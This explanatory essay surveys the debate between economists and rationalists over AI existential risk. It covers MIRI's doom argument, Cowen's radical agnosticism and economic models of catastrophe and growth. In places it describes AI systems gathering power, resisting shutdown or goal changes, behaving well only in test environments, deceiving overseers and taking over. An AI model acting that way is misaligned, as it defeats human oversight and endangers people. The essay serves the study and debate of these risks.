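# The dispute between economists and the rationalist community over AI risk

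## Who is arguing, and about what

Economists and the rationalist community disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence is likely to cause human extinction or permanently take humanity's future out of its control. Both outcomes are called existential risks. The argument began on blogs in the late 2000s and grew much louder in 2023, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. Views vary within each group. Some economists expect AI to bring enormous change, and some rationalists expect humanity to survive.

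The rationalist community is a loose network of writers and readers around the forum LessWrong, the blog Astral Codex Ten and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. Many members think AI may cause human extinction. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has argued this for almost two decades. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, writes Astral Codex Ten, and Zvi Mowshowitz writes a weekly newsletter on AI. Yudkowsky expects extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, whereas Alexander put the chance of catastrophe at about a third in 2023.

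Four economists come up most often. Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok teach at George Mason University and write the blog Marginal Revolution. Their colleague Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008, when few people in either field had heard of AI risk. Daron Acemoglu, at MIT, shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for work on how institutions are formed and affect prosperity.

### The argument for doom

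Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, set out MIRI's case as a short chain of claims. With the step about power spelled out, it runs like this:

1. AI can become far more capable than people. Human ability is no ceiling. In the board game Go, programs went in about a year from never having beaten a professional to never losing to the best ones.
2. Very capable systems will pursue goals, because carrying a long project through means choosing actions for their results.
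3. Those goals will differ from the ones the makers intend. Making them match is the problem of alignment, and nobody has a reliable method for it.
4. Power helps with almost any goal. A system that wants nearly anything has reason to gather money and computers, and to avoid being switched off.
5. If such a system is better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, people lose control of it, and probably their lives.

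MIRI's researchers conclude that the expected outcome with today's methods is extinction, and they call for an aggressive policy response. Their argument does not require the AI to be conscious or to hate anyone.

Bryan Caplan, another George Mason economist, had asked why anyone should worry about this scenario when they don't worry about so many other frightening ones. Yudkowsky (2016) replied with a numbered list of this kind and asked which statement Caplan denied. One statement was the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind of any intelligence can serve almost any goal, so intelligence alone does not make it kind.

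The challenge is fair, but a critic can doubt the conclusion without denying any single step. If someone gives each of the five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8^5, or about 33%. That person finds every step probable and still expects humanity to survive, though a 33% risk is good reason for alarm.

### How economists approach it

When economists study a new technology, they tend to ask who gains from deploying it, how long firms take to reorganise around it, and what happened when similar technologies arrived. Cowen and Acemoglu both reason this way throughout their July 2026 interview on Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler (*Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, 2026).

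Cowen thought competition left little danger of AI centralising power, since many large American firms already run open-source models that are, by some accounts, only nine months behind the best proprietary ones. He expected the gains to go to users, as they did with electricity and antibiotics. Acemoglu put the probability of such a future at about 30%, but said he was making the number up.

Cowen used the computing boom of 1995 to 1998, when productivity growth rose by at least half a percentage point, as a base rate. He said he would be shocked if AI raised it by less. Acemoglu answered that firms had been making the investments behind that boom for twenty years, and that productivity growth over the whole period to 2008 was not especially rapid. Most of their disagreement about the boom came from using different starting dates. Acemoglu also pointed to diffusion, the spread of a technology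 through the economy. Models had improved faster than he expected in 2024, but usable applications had come slowly.

This way of thinking is mostly about what people and firms will do with AI, so it doesn't fully answer the doom argument, which is about what the AI itself will do. If ten thousand companies run copies of one model and that model has a bad goal, every copy has the same bad goal, however decentralised its use. An economist can reply that firms using different models, each with its own money at stake, would notice trouble early. Which side is right depends on how alike the models are and how well they can hide their aims, neither of which we can learn from the history of electricity.

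Cowen once answered the doom argument more directly. In an interview from before GPT-4's release, excerpted in Book Haven's *I’ve never been convinced that AI will rise up*, he objected that a language model can't act on the physical world in the way the doom scenario requires, and that it doesn't think. Both objections were about the systems of the time. In March 2023 he argued more broadly that nobody can foresee where AI leads. By 2026 he was telling Acemoglu that models seemed to be improving at an accelerating pace, but he still rejected what he called the "crazy utopian or dystopian estimates".

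Economists aren't the only people who reason this way. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet and object to treating it as a separate species.

### Five questions that run together

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, separates the safety advocates' claim that AI will transform the world from their further claim that this might kill everyone, which a person can reject while accepting the first.

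The dispute covers at least five questions. The first is whether AI will be powerful. A common yardstick is transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most human work and so change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The second is whether growth will explode, which usually means total output rising by 30% a year or more. Powerful AI does not guarantee explosive growth, because a task that AI has not sped up can hold back everything that depends on it. The third is how sudden takeoff will be, meaning the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In the extreme case, called foom, one system improves itself so fast that it soon outmatches the rest of the world. The fourth is whether extinction is likely, and the fifth is what anyone should do.

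| | Powerful AI? | Explosive growth? | Sudden takeoff? | Extinction likely? | Policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cowen | Yes | No, a modest rise | No | Unconvinced | Go ahead |
| Tabarrok | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Acemoglu | Capable but uneven | No | No, adoption is slow | Fears other harms more | Steer AI towards helping workers |
| Hanson | Yes, in time | Yes | Fast, but shared by many actors | No | Rely on ordinary testing |
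| Yudkowsky | Yes | Perhaps not before catastrophe | Yes | Yes, with present methods | Stop building it, worldwide |
| Alexander | Yes | Quite possibly | Over months or years | A serious chance | No unilateral stop |

A person's position on AI policy does not follow from their view of the danger. According to Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, Alexander thinks the danger is real but opposes worried companies halting on their own. Decker, an economics blogger whose post an AI company sponsored, agrees, arguing that if the leaders stopped, the companies behind them would catch up and take bigger risks.

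The dashes beside Tabarrok's name mark questions he did not address in two posts of September 2026. The posts give little support for grouping him with Cowen, though the two share a blog. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test. By mid-2026 another model did about as well for $0.0004. Tabarrok summarized the trend as "Smarter and cheaper." He added that this makes the threat from open models smaller than it looks, since frontier models keep getting cheaper at every level of ability. That is in tension with Cowen's argument in July, which relied on open models to keep power from concentrating.

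Four days earlier, Tabarrok (2026) had reprinted in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* a long passage by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson wrote that the Singularity, the point at which AI begins to remake the world, had already started, and that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge civilisation would face in our lifetimes. Tabarrok evidently thought the passage worth reading, but he added no comment, so the reprint is only weak evidence that he agreed. Aaronson gave no probability of extinction.

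### Acemoglu and Alexander in 2021

An exchange from July 2021 shows how the two sides fail to address each other's arguments. In *The AI we should fear is already here*, a Washington Post opinion piece, Acemoglu (2021) argued that people alarmed about AI were looking too far ahead. Almost all progress, he wrote, had come on narrow tasks and involved nothing close to true reasoning, but narrow AI was already doing harm. In his research with three co-authors, firms that raised their AI adoption by 1% cut their hiring by about 1%. He wrote that AI also helped China surveil the Uyghurs, influenced American bail and sentencing decisions, and distorted debate on social media. Because the technology was still mediocre, it displaced workers without raising productivity enough to create new demand for labour. People should attend to these harms, he concluded, and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence."

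Alexander's reply, Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, reduced Acemoglu's argument to the inference that because AI is dangerous now, it can't be dangerous later. Alexander argued that nobody accepts this inference elsewhere. Climate change already contributes to wildfires, for example, but that is no reason to dismiss the risk of a famine in 2100. He also looked up the hiring paper, which found the effect within individual establishments but no discernible relationship between exposure to AI and employment or wages across occupations or industries, so even the present harm was hard to detect. His most important point was that superintelligent AI would pose a different kind of danger. Any general-purpose technology will help tyrants and put some people out of work, as electricity did to lamplighters, but superintelligent AI would be a new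 class of actor, whose ethics people only partly control.

Alexander is right that, logically, the op-ed fails as an argument that future AI is safe. A more charitable reading is that Acemoglu was talking about priorities. Attention is limited, and working on a remote danger takes effort away from problems that people can fix today. This argument doesn't assume that superintelligence would be harmless, but it holds only if superintelligence is remote, early work on it is useless, and the two worries compete.

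Several readers defended these premises better than the op-ed had, and Alexander published their comments in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*. Eugene Norman rejected the climate parallel because future climate change is an acceleration of what is already happening, whereas narrow AI might never lead to superintelligence. Alexander answered that "narrow" describes the finished program better than the method behind it. A formula for parole decisions can only ever make parole decisions, but the learning system that DeepMind used for Go also mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi, and researchers kept widening its range. Events have since favoured Alexander, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, reports Acemoglu praising AI's mathematical proofs and saying that only someone with their head in the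 sand could still call it a "stochastic parrot", a machine that strings together plausible words.

To argue against starting work on AI safety early, a reader called Dionysus imagined a military engineer in Constantinople in 1400 who foresees weapons that destroy whole cities and proposes a Gunpowder Safety Committee. The engineer is right about the trend, but his committee is useless because nobody will discover uranium for centuries. The example seems to me more than clever, because it suggests an alternative, which is to wait until the problem is better defined.

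Alexander granted that it is hard to fix a problem before having examples of it to study, but he argued that researchers can build toy versions now. He cited an AI that learned to recognise its test environment, behaved well there, and went back to misbehaving outside it. He also noted that the lesson of historical analogies depends mostly on which comparison is chosen. For example, a Byzantine who worried about Ottoman cannon would have been right.

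Acemoglu (2021) conceded in *Harms of AI* that there was no conclusive evidence that the harms he described were imminent or substantial, but he recommended understanding them before they became hard or impossible to reverse. Rationalists make much the same case for early work on superintelligence.

Whether the two worries compete is an empirical matter. Astral Codex Ten's *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* compares concerns to goods. Some are substitutes and others are complements, where more of one raises demand for the other, and it is hard to tell in advance which are which. Albergotti (2026) still makes the charge of distraction in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warning that blind belief in talk of extinction means missing real risks such as economic destabilisation. A more cynical version holds that AI companies spread the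 fear on purpose. Alexander (2026) disputes this in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The survey is a good answer to the claim about motives, but it doesn't address where attention should go.

Acemoglu has since accepted much of the claim about wrong goals, though he is still suspicious of the people who choose those goals. In October 2026 he asked on Twitter whether the problem is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence". He now calls it obvious that current models do things misaligned with human objectives, and asks which humans and whose objectives. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) collects his questions with replies by the economist Joshua Gans.

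### Economists who do not fit

"Mainstream economists" is a poor name for this group. Hanson is unusual in the profession for his decades of work on the far future, and Cowen for expecting educated 20-year-olds to live to 100, partly thanks to AI. Acemoglu is closer to the centre of the field, but Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, who is just as prominent on this subject, expects substantially larger productivity gains from AI than Acemoglu does.

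Other economists share the fear. Jakub Growiec of the SGH Warsaw School of Economics has written a paper called "The Economics of p(doom)", after the slang for one's probability of an AI catastrophe. On a rationalist forum, he described AI that maximises its own control as the single default outcome, whatever its final goal. The pro-growth writer Pethokoukis, in his newsletter piece *The economics of AI apocalypse*, took the paper as a reminder that some people worried about AI want its development to end altogether.

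The economics writer Noah Smith has publicly changed his tone on AI risk. An earlier post on his blog, Noahpinion, explained why he was "not very afraid" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. In September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and news of his announcement spread around the world. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) pointed out that researchers had been saying such things for years. He wondered whether people were now more willing to listen because AI had solved a famous mathematical problem, or because a swarm of AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. He thought the safety movement still lacked a way to make sceptics properly scared, and China too.

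Smith's fear differs somewhat from Yudkowsky's. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubted that runaway self-improvement is the right thing to argue about. In December, Smith and Naam (2026) wrote in *AI biosecurity* about pathogens that people might design with AI's help, which Smith considers the most pressing issue facing humanity. In that scenario people intend the harm and the AI needs no goals of its own, so Smith would still be afraid even if most of MIRI's chain of argument were false.

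## Radical uncertainty and the demand for a formal model

Cowen (2023) published his fullest answer to the doom argument on Marginal Revolution on 27 March, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out. The essay, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, combines a claim about what anyone can know with a claim about what choices America has. Its argument goes roughly as follows:

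1. Nobody foresaw the long-run effects of fire, printing or fossil fuels, and nobody can foresee those of AI.
2. Every specific AI future is therefore unlikely, including one in which humanity dies out.
3. A story of destruction is easier to tell than a story of how a whole society adjusts, so people who keep arguing about the far future talk themselves into pessimism.
4. Americans have lived through an unusual calm, with their country dominant and no truly radical new technology. That calm is ending whatever they do about AI.
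5. AI could bring immense benefits, while a pause could hand the lead to China, and no international agreement is on offer.
6. So America should "take the plunge".

Cowen called his attitude radical agnosticism. It rests on radical uncertainty, which is uncertainty so deep that, on some views, nobody can sensibly give a probability. He expected disruption. He wrote that printing helped bring about the wars of religion as well as modern science, and that anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. He did not oppose work on alignment, and had funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

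### Whether uncertainty is reassuring

Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, he wrote, the situation would be as uncertain as possible, and nobody would find that comforting.

Alexander then looked for a better argument that Cowen might have had in mind. Perhaps Cowen meant that humanity has survived a hundred or so major inventions since agriculture, so the next one probably won't kill everyone. Alexander answered this base rate with another, of about 100%. About a dozen times, he said, an ape or early human species has given rise to a more intelligent successor, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor. This comparison is poor, since a population that slowly evolves into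 a new species hasn't been killed. But Alexander only needed it to show how much the estimate depends on the choice of comparison, and Cowen had given no reason for choosing inventions.

Or perhaps Cowen meant that extinction is one of very many possible futures, and so deserves only a small share of the probability. This argument is close to premise 2, and it doesn't work, because extinction is a category that contains many specific futures. Suppose AI could go in 100 equally likely ways. Each has only a 1% chance, but if people die out in 30 of them, the risk of extinction is 30%.

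Mowshowitz, who answered the essay paragraph by paragraph, thought that most of them do, for much the same reasons as MIRI. He considered this conclusion robust because it does not depend on any one detailed scenario. He also doubted premise 1. Nobody could have predicted human history from the discovery of fire, but someone might well have guessed that humans would use it to gain more control over nature, multiply, and destroy much of what other animals need. The doom argument needs only rough forecasts of that kind.

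However, the right rough forecast is easy to pick out in hindsight. Premise 1 is still a good reason to be less sure than Yudkowsky is. But anyone who would lower an estimate of 95% out of humility should also raise an estimate of 0.1%.

Premise 3 may be true of many people who read about AI risk. But Cowen's reason for it was that destroying is easier than creating, and if that is true in the world as well as in stories, it is a reason to worry.

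Alexander's quotations from the essay skip premises 4 and 5 and resume at the conclusion. As a result, he presents Cowen as concluding that AI will be fine. Cowen concluded that America should go ahead with AI, which could be right even if AI is very dangerous. Cowen had himself raised the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land safely, and he answered that staying on the ground is not an option.

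This part of the argument compares p, the chance of extinction if America goes ahead, with q, the chance if it pauses. The decision depends on the gap between them and on what else each choice brings, so a large p alone is not enough to decide. If China would build the same systems a year later, q might be as high as p. Mowshowitz accepted this logic and illustrated it with numbers he did not endorse. In his example, if extinction is 50% likely when America builds AI quickly and 75% likely when China builds it, then perhaps America should go first, with a heavy heart and without pretending that 50% is nearly zero.

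He disputed the facts. He wasn't convinced that China could do more than imitate, and he thought that treating the race as inevitable would make it faster and less safe. He said that if everyone must board some plane eventually, the thing to do now is work on airplane safety. Cowen's evidence against a deal was that governments couldn't revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. Those failures show that agreement is hard, but the United States and the Soviet Union did agree to limit nuclear tests in 1963, a year after they nearly went to war. Premise 4 also gives Cowen's argument less support than he wanted. The end of American dominance would be a great upheaval, but it would not by itself kill everyone, so it doesn't make an additional risk of extinction any less serious.

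Alexander held that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and that anyone with a different number needs to make a specific case for it. This rule has a problem too, because its answers depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose the possible outcomes are that AI kills everyone, that AI takes control but lets people live, and that people stay in control. Someone totally ignorant about each would give each 50%, for a total of 150%.

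Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, supply another example. They split the road to doom into four uncertain events. Transformative AI arrives (p₁), it takes over (p₂), and its goals are wrong from the start (p₃), or else its goals are right at first but nobody can correct them when they later go wrong (p₄). The probability of doom is then

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

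With 50% for every event, this comes to 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19%. Someone who knows nothing about the subject therefore gets 50% by asking one question and 19% by asking four. Alexander based his estimate at the time, 33%, on thinking about the subject, not on the rule, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

It also doesn't answer his complaint that Cowen never gave a number. Cowen called extinction a "distant possibility", which could mean 10% or 0.01%. He might say that radical uncertainty rules out any figure, but then he needs a way of choosing without one. The best-known is maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and it doesn't favour going ahead with AI. It favours pausing, unless a pause could also end in extinction by way of Chinese AI, in which case the worst outcomes are equally bad and the rule doesn't favour either option.

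### Cowen asks for a model

Within weeks, Cowen responded to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, which argued that natural selection would probably favour AIs over humans. Hendrycks put the chance of doom above 80%. In his April 2023 post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Cowen asked why Hendrycks had relied on verbal arguments when evolutionary biology and economics use many formal models. He wanted to see a formal model that included two simple ideas.

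One argument was that people keep and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. AIs will therefore evolve to please us, at least for a while, and few people want a ruthless assistant. The other argument was that people can offer AIs principal-agent contracts, which tie an agent's reward to its results. In the textbook theory, an agent that doesn't mind risk can bear all the gains and losses from its work, which gives it a full incentive to work well. An agent that dislikes risk needs some insurance against bad luck, so it shirks a little.

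Both ideas belong in a model of the next few years, but they are less useful for modeling superhuman AI. Users choose AIs based on what they can see, so they may prefer an AI that hides its mistakes well to one that admits them. A contract works only as long as people control something the AI wants and can enforce the terms. Cowen limited both points to the early period, whereas the doom argument is mostly about what comes after.

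In May he repeated the challenge on EconTalk, Russ Roberts's economics podcast. The forum post *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes the main passages. Cowen had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world would end, and had concluded that in about 20 years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done." With COVID and climate change, he said, anyone can look up the models, decide whether they like them, and check them against data. According to the episode description in Cowen's *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he also thought the worriers were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state to address an uncertain risk.

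The demand is in tension with the March essay. If nobody can foresee where AI leads, a model of how it ends the world would be worth very little, and Cowen should expect to reject every one he sees. A commenter on the forum post made nearly this point, dismissing any such mathematics as "pretense of knowledge". The phrase comes from Friedrich Hayek, whom Cowen had invoked in March on the limits of what people can know. Cowen can reconcile the two positions by treating agnosticism as the default and accepting that a model could change his mind. He would then have to defend that default, since to "go ahead" with AI is not a neutral choice.

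One commenter on LessWrong asked what mathematical model, ten million years ago, could have shown that the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth could have crushed a chimpanzee in a fight, and there was no trend to extrapolate. Anyone who saw the danger would have had to tell a speculative story about apes inventing weapons. The example shows that a threat can be real even when there is no data to fit a model to. But it doesn't help anyone tell a true speculative story from the many false ones, which is why Cowen wanted a model.

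Others said that suitable models already existed. In an exchange preserved in *All of Joe Brenton's Comments + Replies*, Samuel Dylan Martin proposed Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR), a chain of conditional probabilities. The user estimates the chance that someone develops AI that can plan and understands its strategic situation, then the chance that such an AI is misaligned, then that a misaligned one does damage once deployed, and then that the damage is beyond repair. Some of these estimates can come from technical models. Martin thought expert judgement was suited to the rest, and noted that COVID forecasting had also combined a straightforward epidemic model with much looser work on how the public would respond.

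A chain like this can show which step two people disagree about. But someone who enters 40% for "misaligned" is only recording an opinion, whereas an epidemiologist can use case counts to estimate how fast a virus spreads. Another participant guessed that Cowen wanted an economist's model, in which AI companies, regulators, thieves and the AIs themselves follow their incentives and the modeller sees what happens. One reader built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once the AI's skill at deception overtakes human oversight. The reader reported that Cowen agreed it was cool but not actual evidence.

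The challenge had its own prediction market on the site Manifold. The market would resolve to "yes" if Cowen publicly acknowledged by 15 October 2023 that somebody had developed a mathematical model of the risk, so it was a bet on Cowen's opinion more than on the state of research.

Taken literally, Cowen's claim was already false. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) cites a 2018 model by the economist Joshua Gans of an AI that wants only to make paperclips. The AI would have to delegate to other AIs to seize all resources, and it may hold back because it may be unable to control them. Gans's model describes the process Cowen asked about, though its conclusion is reassuring.

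In November 2025 Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of a company that aims to automate work, argued in "Unfalsifiable stories of doom" that predictions of AI doom cannot be tested against evidence. The argument has some force, because if a badly behaved AI shows that alignment has failed, and a well-behaved one may only be waiting to misbehave, then no behaviour can count against the theory.

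But most steps of the doom argument come before the catastrophe, and researchers can test them. They can check, for example, whether AI systems resist changes to their goals, as Anthropic's model Claude did in a 2024 experiment that Growiec and Prettner cite. To make such results informative, the people who fear doom should say in advance what would lower their estimates. A good candidate would be more capable models accepting correction even with no sign that anyone was watching. The last step is falsifiable too, since a superhuman AI built by present methods that left people alive would refute it. But that test would come too late to be useful, both for the claim of doom and for the claim that everything will be fine.

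### What economists have modelled since

Economists now have a small literature on AI catastrophe. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's "Cooperating against Catastrophe" and three papers by Li Gan on the pacing of AI and agreements to restrain it. Most of the earlier work weighs economic growth against the risk of extinction.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how long a society should run an AI that makes people richer but might kill them all. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year, against the usual 2%, and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Running it a little longer is worthwhile as long as

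yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth,

with the value of a year of life expressed as a multiple of annual consumption. A typical American figure is $250,000 for a year of life, and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so the multiple today is about 6. Since 1% × 6 is 6%, which is less than 10%, the society should switch the AI on.

The multiple rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose. How fast it rises depends on how much they still gain from extra consumption. Jones first used logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The multiple is then 6 plus the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption has grown. The society should stop when the multiple reaches 10, because 1% × 10 equals the 10% growth rate. That happens when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes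 4 ÷ 0.10 = 40 years at 10% a year. The chance of surviving 40 years is e^(−0.01 × 40), or 67%, so this society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the yearly risk is 2%, then 2% × 6 is 12%, and the society should never switch the AI on. If the risk stays at 1% but the value people place on extra consumption falls faster as they get rich (a coefficient of risk aversion of 2, where logarithmic utility has 1), the 40 years shrink to 4.5 and the total risk to 4%. Better medicine raises the risk the society accepts. In a second version of the model, with that same coefficient and a one-off risk, the society accepts up to 4.9% for faster growth alone, but 29% if AI also halves the death rate. Jones described his two yearly risks as "completely made up". He also noted that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the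 certain death of a tenth of the population, which many people would reject.

His later paper, Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming and estimates how much spending on safety is justified. A rough answer multiplies three numbers. The first is the risk, 1%. The second is the value of the rest of an average American's life, about 180 times a year's consumption. The third is the effectiveness of spending, which Jones supposed was at least 0.01, meaning that spending 1% more would cut the risk by at least 0.01% of its level. Using 0.01, the product is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8% of GDP. His full baseline model gives 15.8% a year, even though it places no value on future generations. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to COVID, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

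The effectiveness of spending is the least certain of the three numbers. The baseline assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the risk that money can remove, and nobody knows whether that is right. When Jones assumed both a low risk and ineffective spending, the best amount to spend fell to zero.

Growiec and Prettner reach a far more cautious conclusion. In their main case, AI raises growth to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and the coefficient of risk aversion is 1.5. A planner acting for humanity should then accept AI only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%. With logarithmic utility and everything else the same, the limit is 45%.

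The limit of 0.28% is so low in large part because of a choice of scale. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to stay alive, apparently because annual consumption is measured in dollars and subsistence is set at one dollar. This makes a year of life worth about 430 times annual consumption, compared with the 6 times that Jones used, so hardly anything AI could offer would justify risking it. Using Jones's 6 in the same calculation raises the limit to about 16%. The case for spending much more on safety still holds after this correction, since Jones reached a similar conclusion with the ordinary value of life.

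All three papers take the risk as an input. Jones chose 1%. Growiec and Prettner picked values for their four probabilities to match published guesses ranging from Yann LeCun's, at under 0.01%, to Yudkowsky's, at over 95%. They wrote that they "refrain from any positive predictions". A government that already believes in some level of risk can use these models to decide how much to give up to avoid it. The models do not meet Cowen's demand, because he wanted to know how the catastrophe would come about and why anyone should think it likely.

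Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, makes the same complaint about this literature and tries to derive the AI's behaviour from its incentives. In his basic model, an AI wants to make paperclips, does not care about people, and needs zinc that people own, which it can buy or steal. The AI does best by stealing if people don't punish it, but does worse than if it had bought the zinc if they do. If punishing the AI would hurt people less than losing the zinc, they will punish it, and an AI that can predict this will buy the zinc.

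Thompson then removes humanity's protections one at a time. An AI too strong to punish may still have rivals, and if people can flee to them, it gains by robbing people less. A patient AI with no rivals has reason to leave people productive so that it can keep taxing them. Even an AI with no long-term stake in humanity can't steal what people haven't yet made, so it may pay them in advance. The worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

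This is much closer to what Cowen asked for, and it makes it easy to see where the two sides disagree. Every version assumes that people own or produce something the AI can't get more cheaply without them. MIRI's researchers would probably reject that assumption. A superintelligence with robots could mine its own zinc, and people would then occupy land and use energy that it could put to better use. In that case patience would make the AI more dangerous, because the longer it planned to stay, the more it would gain from replacing people.

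## Explosive growth and the speed of takeoff

The economists' models of catastrophe treat both the risk and the growth rate as inputs, and assume that AI brings growth of 10% or even 30% a year. Acemoglu's estimate of the growth AI will add is at least a hundred times smaller.

### Acemoglu's estimate

In a paper that he circulated in 2024 and published the next year, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Acemoglu relied on a version of Hulten's theorem. It concerns total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. When a technology makes some tasks cheaper, TFP rises by those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average saving on them. The 2024 version used four numbers:

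1. AI could affect 19.9% of work.
2. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years.
3. AI would cut labour costs there by 27%, the average in early experiments with call-centre workers and writers.
4. Labour makes up 57% of the cost of those tasks.

Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. He then lowered the ten-year figure to less than 0.55%, because the experiments he relied on covered tasks that are easy to learn, and much other work has no clear measure of success for an AI to learn from.

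The first two numbers keep the estimate low. Even if AI did the affected tasks for free, raising the third number, the saving, from 27% to 100%, the total gain would be only 2.6%. The 19.9% came from ratings of which tasks language models of GPT-4's generation could speed up, and the 23% from a study of which computer-vision work was worth automating at the prices of the time. By using these numbers for a whole decade, Acemoglu assumed that AI would gain few new abilities and get little cheaper. He also left out the possibility that AI would speed up science, because he did not expect large effects within ten years.

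Other researchers have put different inputs into the same formula. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) replaces the 27% with a projected productivity gain of 175.1% and drops the 23%, which gives about 20%. That result is too high because the 27% is a cost saving, and a saving can't exceed 100%. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour costs 64% less per unit of output, which lowers the total to 7%, or 1.7% with the 23% restored. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned several of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times his figure. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) also describes a number of that size as plausible.

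Acemoglu kept his method and his conclusion in the 2025 version. In July 2026 he told Cowen that models had improved faster than he expected but useful applications had not. He was in effect backing away from the first number but keeping the second.

### How growth could feed on itself

Acemoglu's formula describes a one-off saving. The case for explosive growth starts from the possibility that AI and robots replace labour altogether. At present, a country that doubles its machines but not its workers gets less than twice the output. If machines did all the work, doubling them would double output, and the economy could spend the extra output on more machines. Ignoring wear and tear, growth would then be

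share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines.

If a dollar of machines produces 33 cents a year and the economy reinvests a quarter of its output, it grows by about 8% a year, which is fast but not explosive. To grow by 30% a year with the same reinvestment, a dollar of machines would have to produce $1.20 a year.

Research could close that gap. AI systems working as researchers would design better chips, robots and algorithms, so each dollar would buy more AI labour, some of which would do more research. Ideas may get harder to find, as they have in many fields, but the number of AI researchers could grow along with output, whereas the number of human researchers depends on population. Aghion, Jones and Jones modelled this in 2019 and found that explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates both production and research. In some versions of the model, output becomes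 infinite on a particular date. Since that can't happen, the result is best read as growth that keeps accelerating until something outside the model, such as limited energy or land, stops it.

### Weak links

Cowen doubts that AI will bring explosive growth. In a January 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he guessed that it would add about half a percentage point a year, taking American growth from roughly 2% to 2.5%. He argued that health care, education and government make up a large part of the economy and adopt new technology slowly, and that the more AI speeds up everything else, the more these sectors hold back overall growth. Over 40 years, an extra half point a year would still make a country about 22% richer than it would otherwise have been.

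Suppose, as a simple case, that AI makes 80% of all work instantaneous, while the other 20% is indispensable and goes no faster than before. Even if everyone moves into the remaining 20%, output can rise at most fivefold. A fivefold rise over 20 years is still growth of about 8% a year, four times the usual American rate.

| Share of work that becomes instantaneous | Maximum output, compared with before | Growth per year over 20 years |
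| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.02 times | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2 times | 3.5% |
| 80% | 5 times | 8.4% |
| 99% | 100 times | 26% |
| 99.5% | 200 times | 30% |

On these assumptions, growth of 30% a year for two decades requires AI to take over practically everything. But even growth of 8% a year would mean that AI had a more than modest effect.

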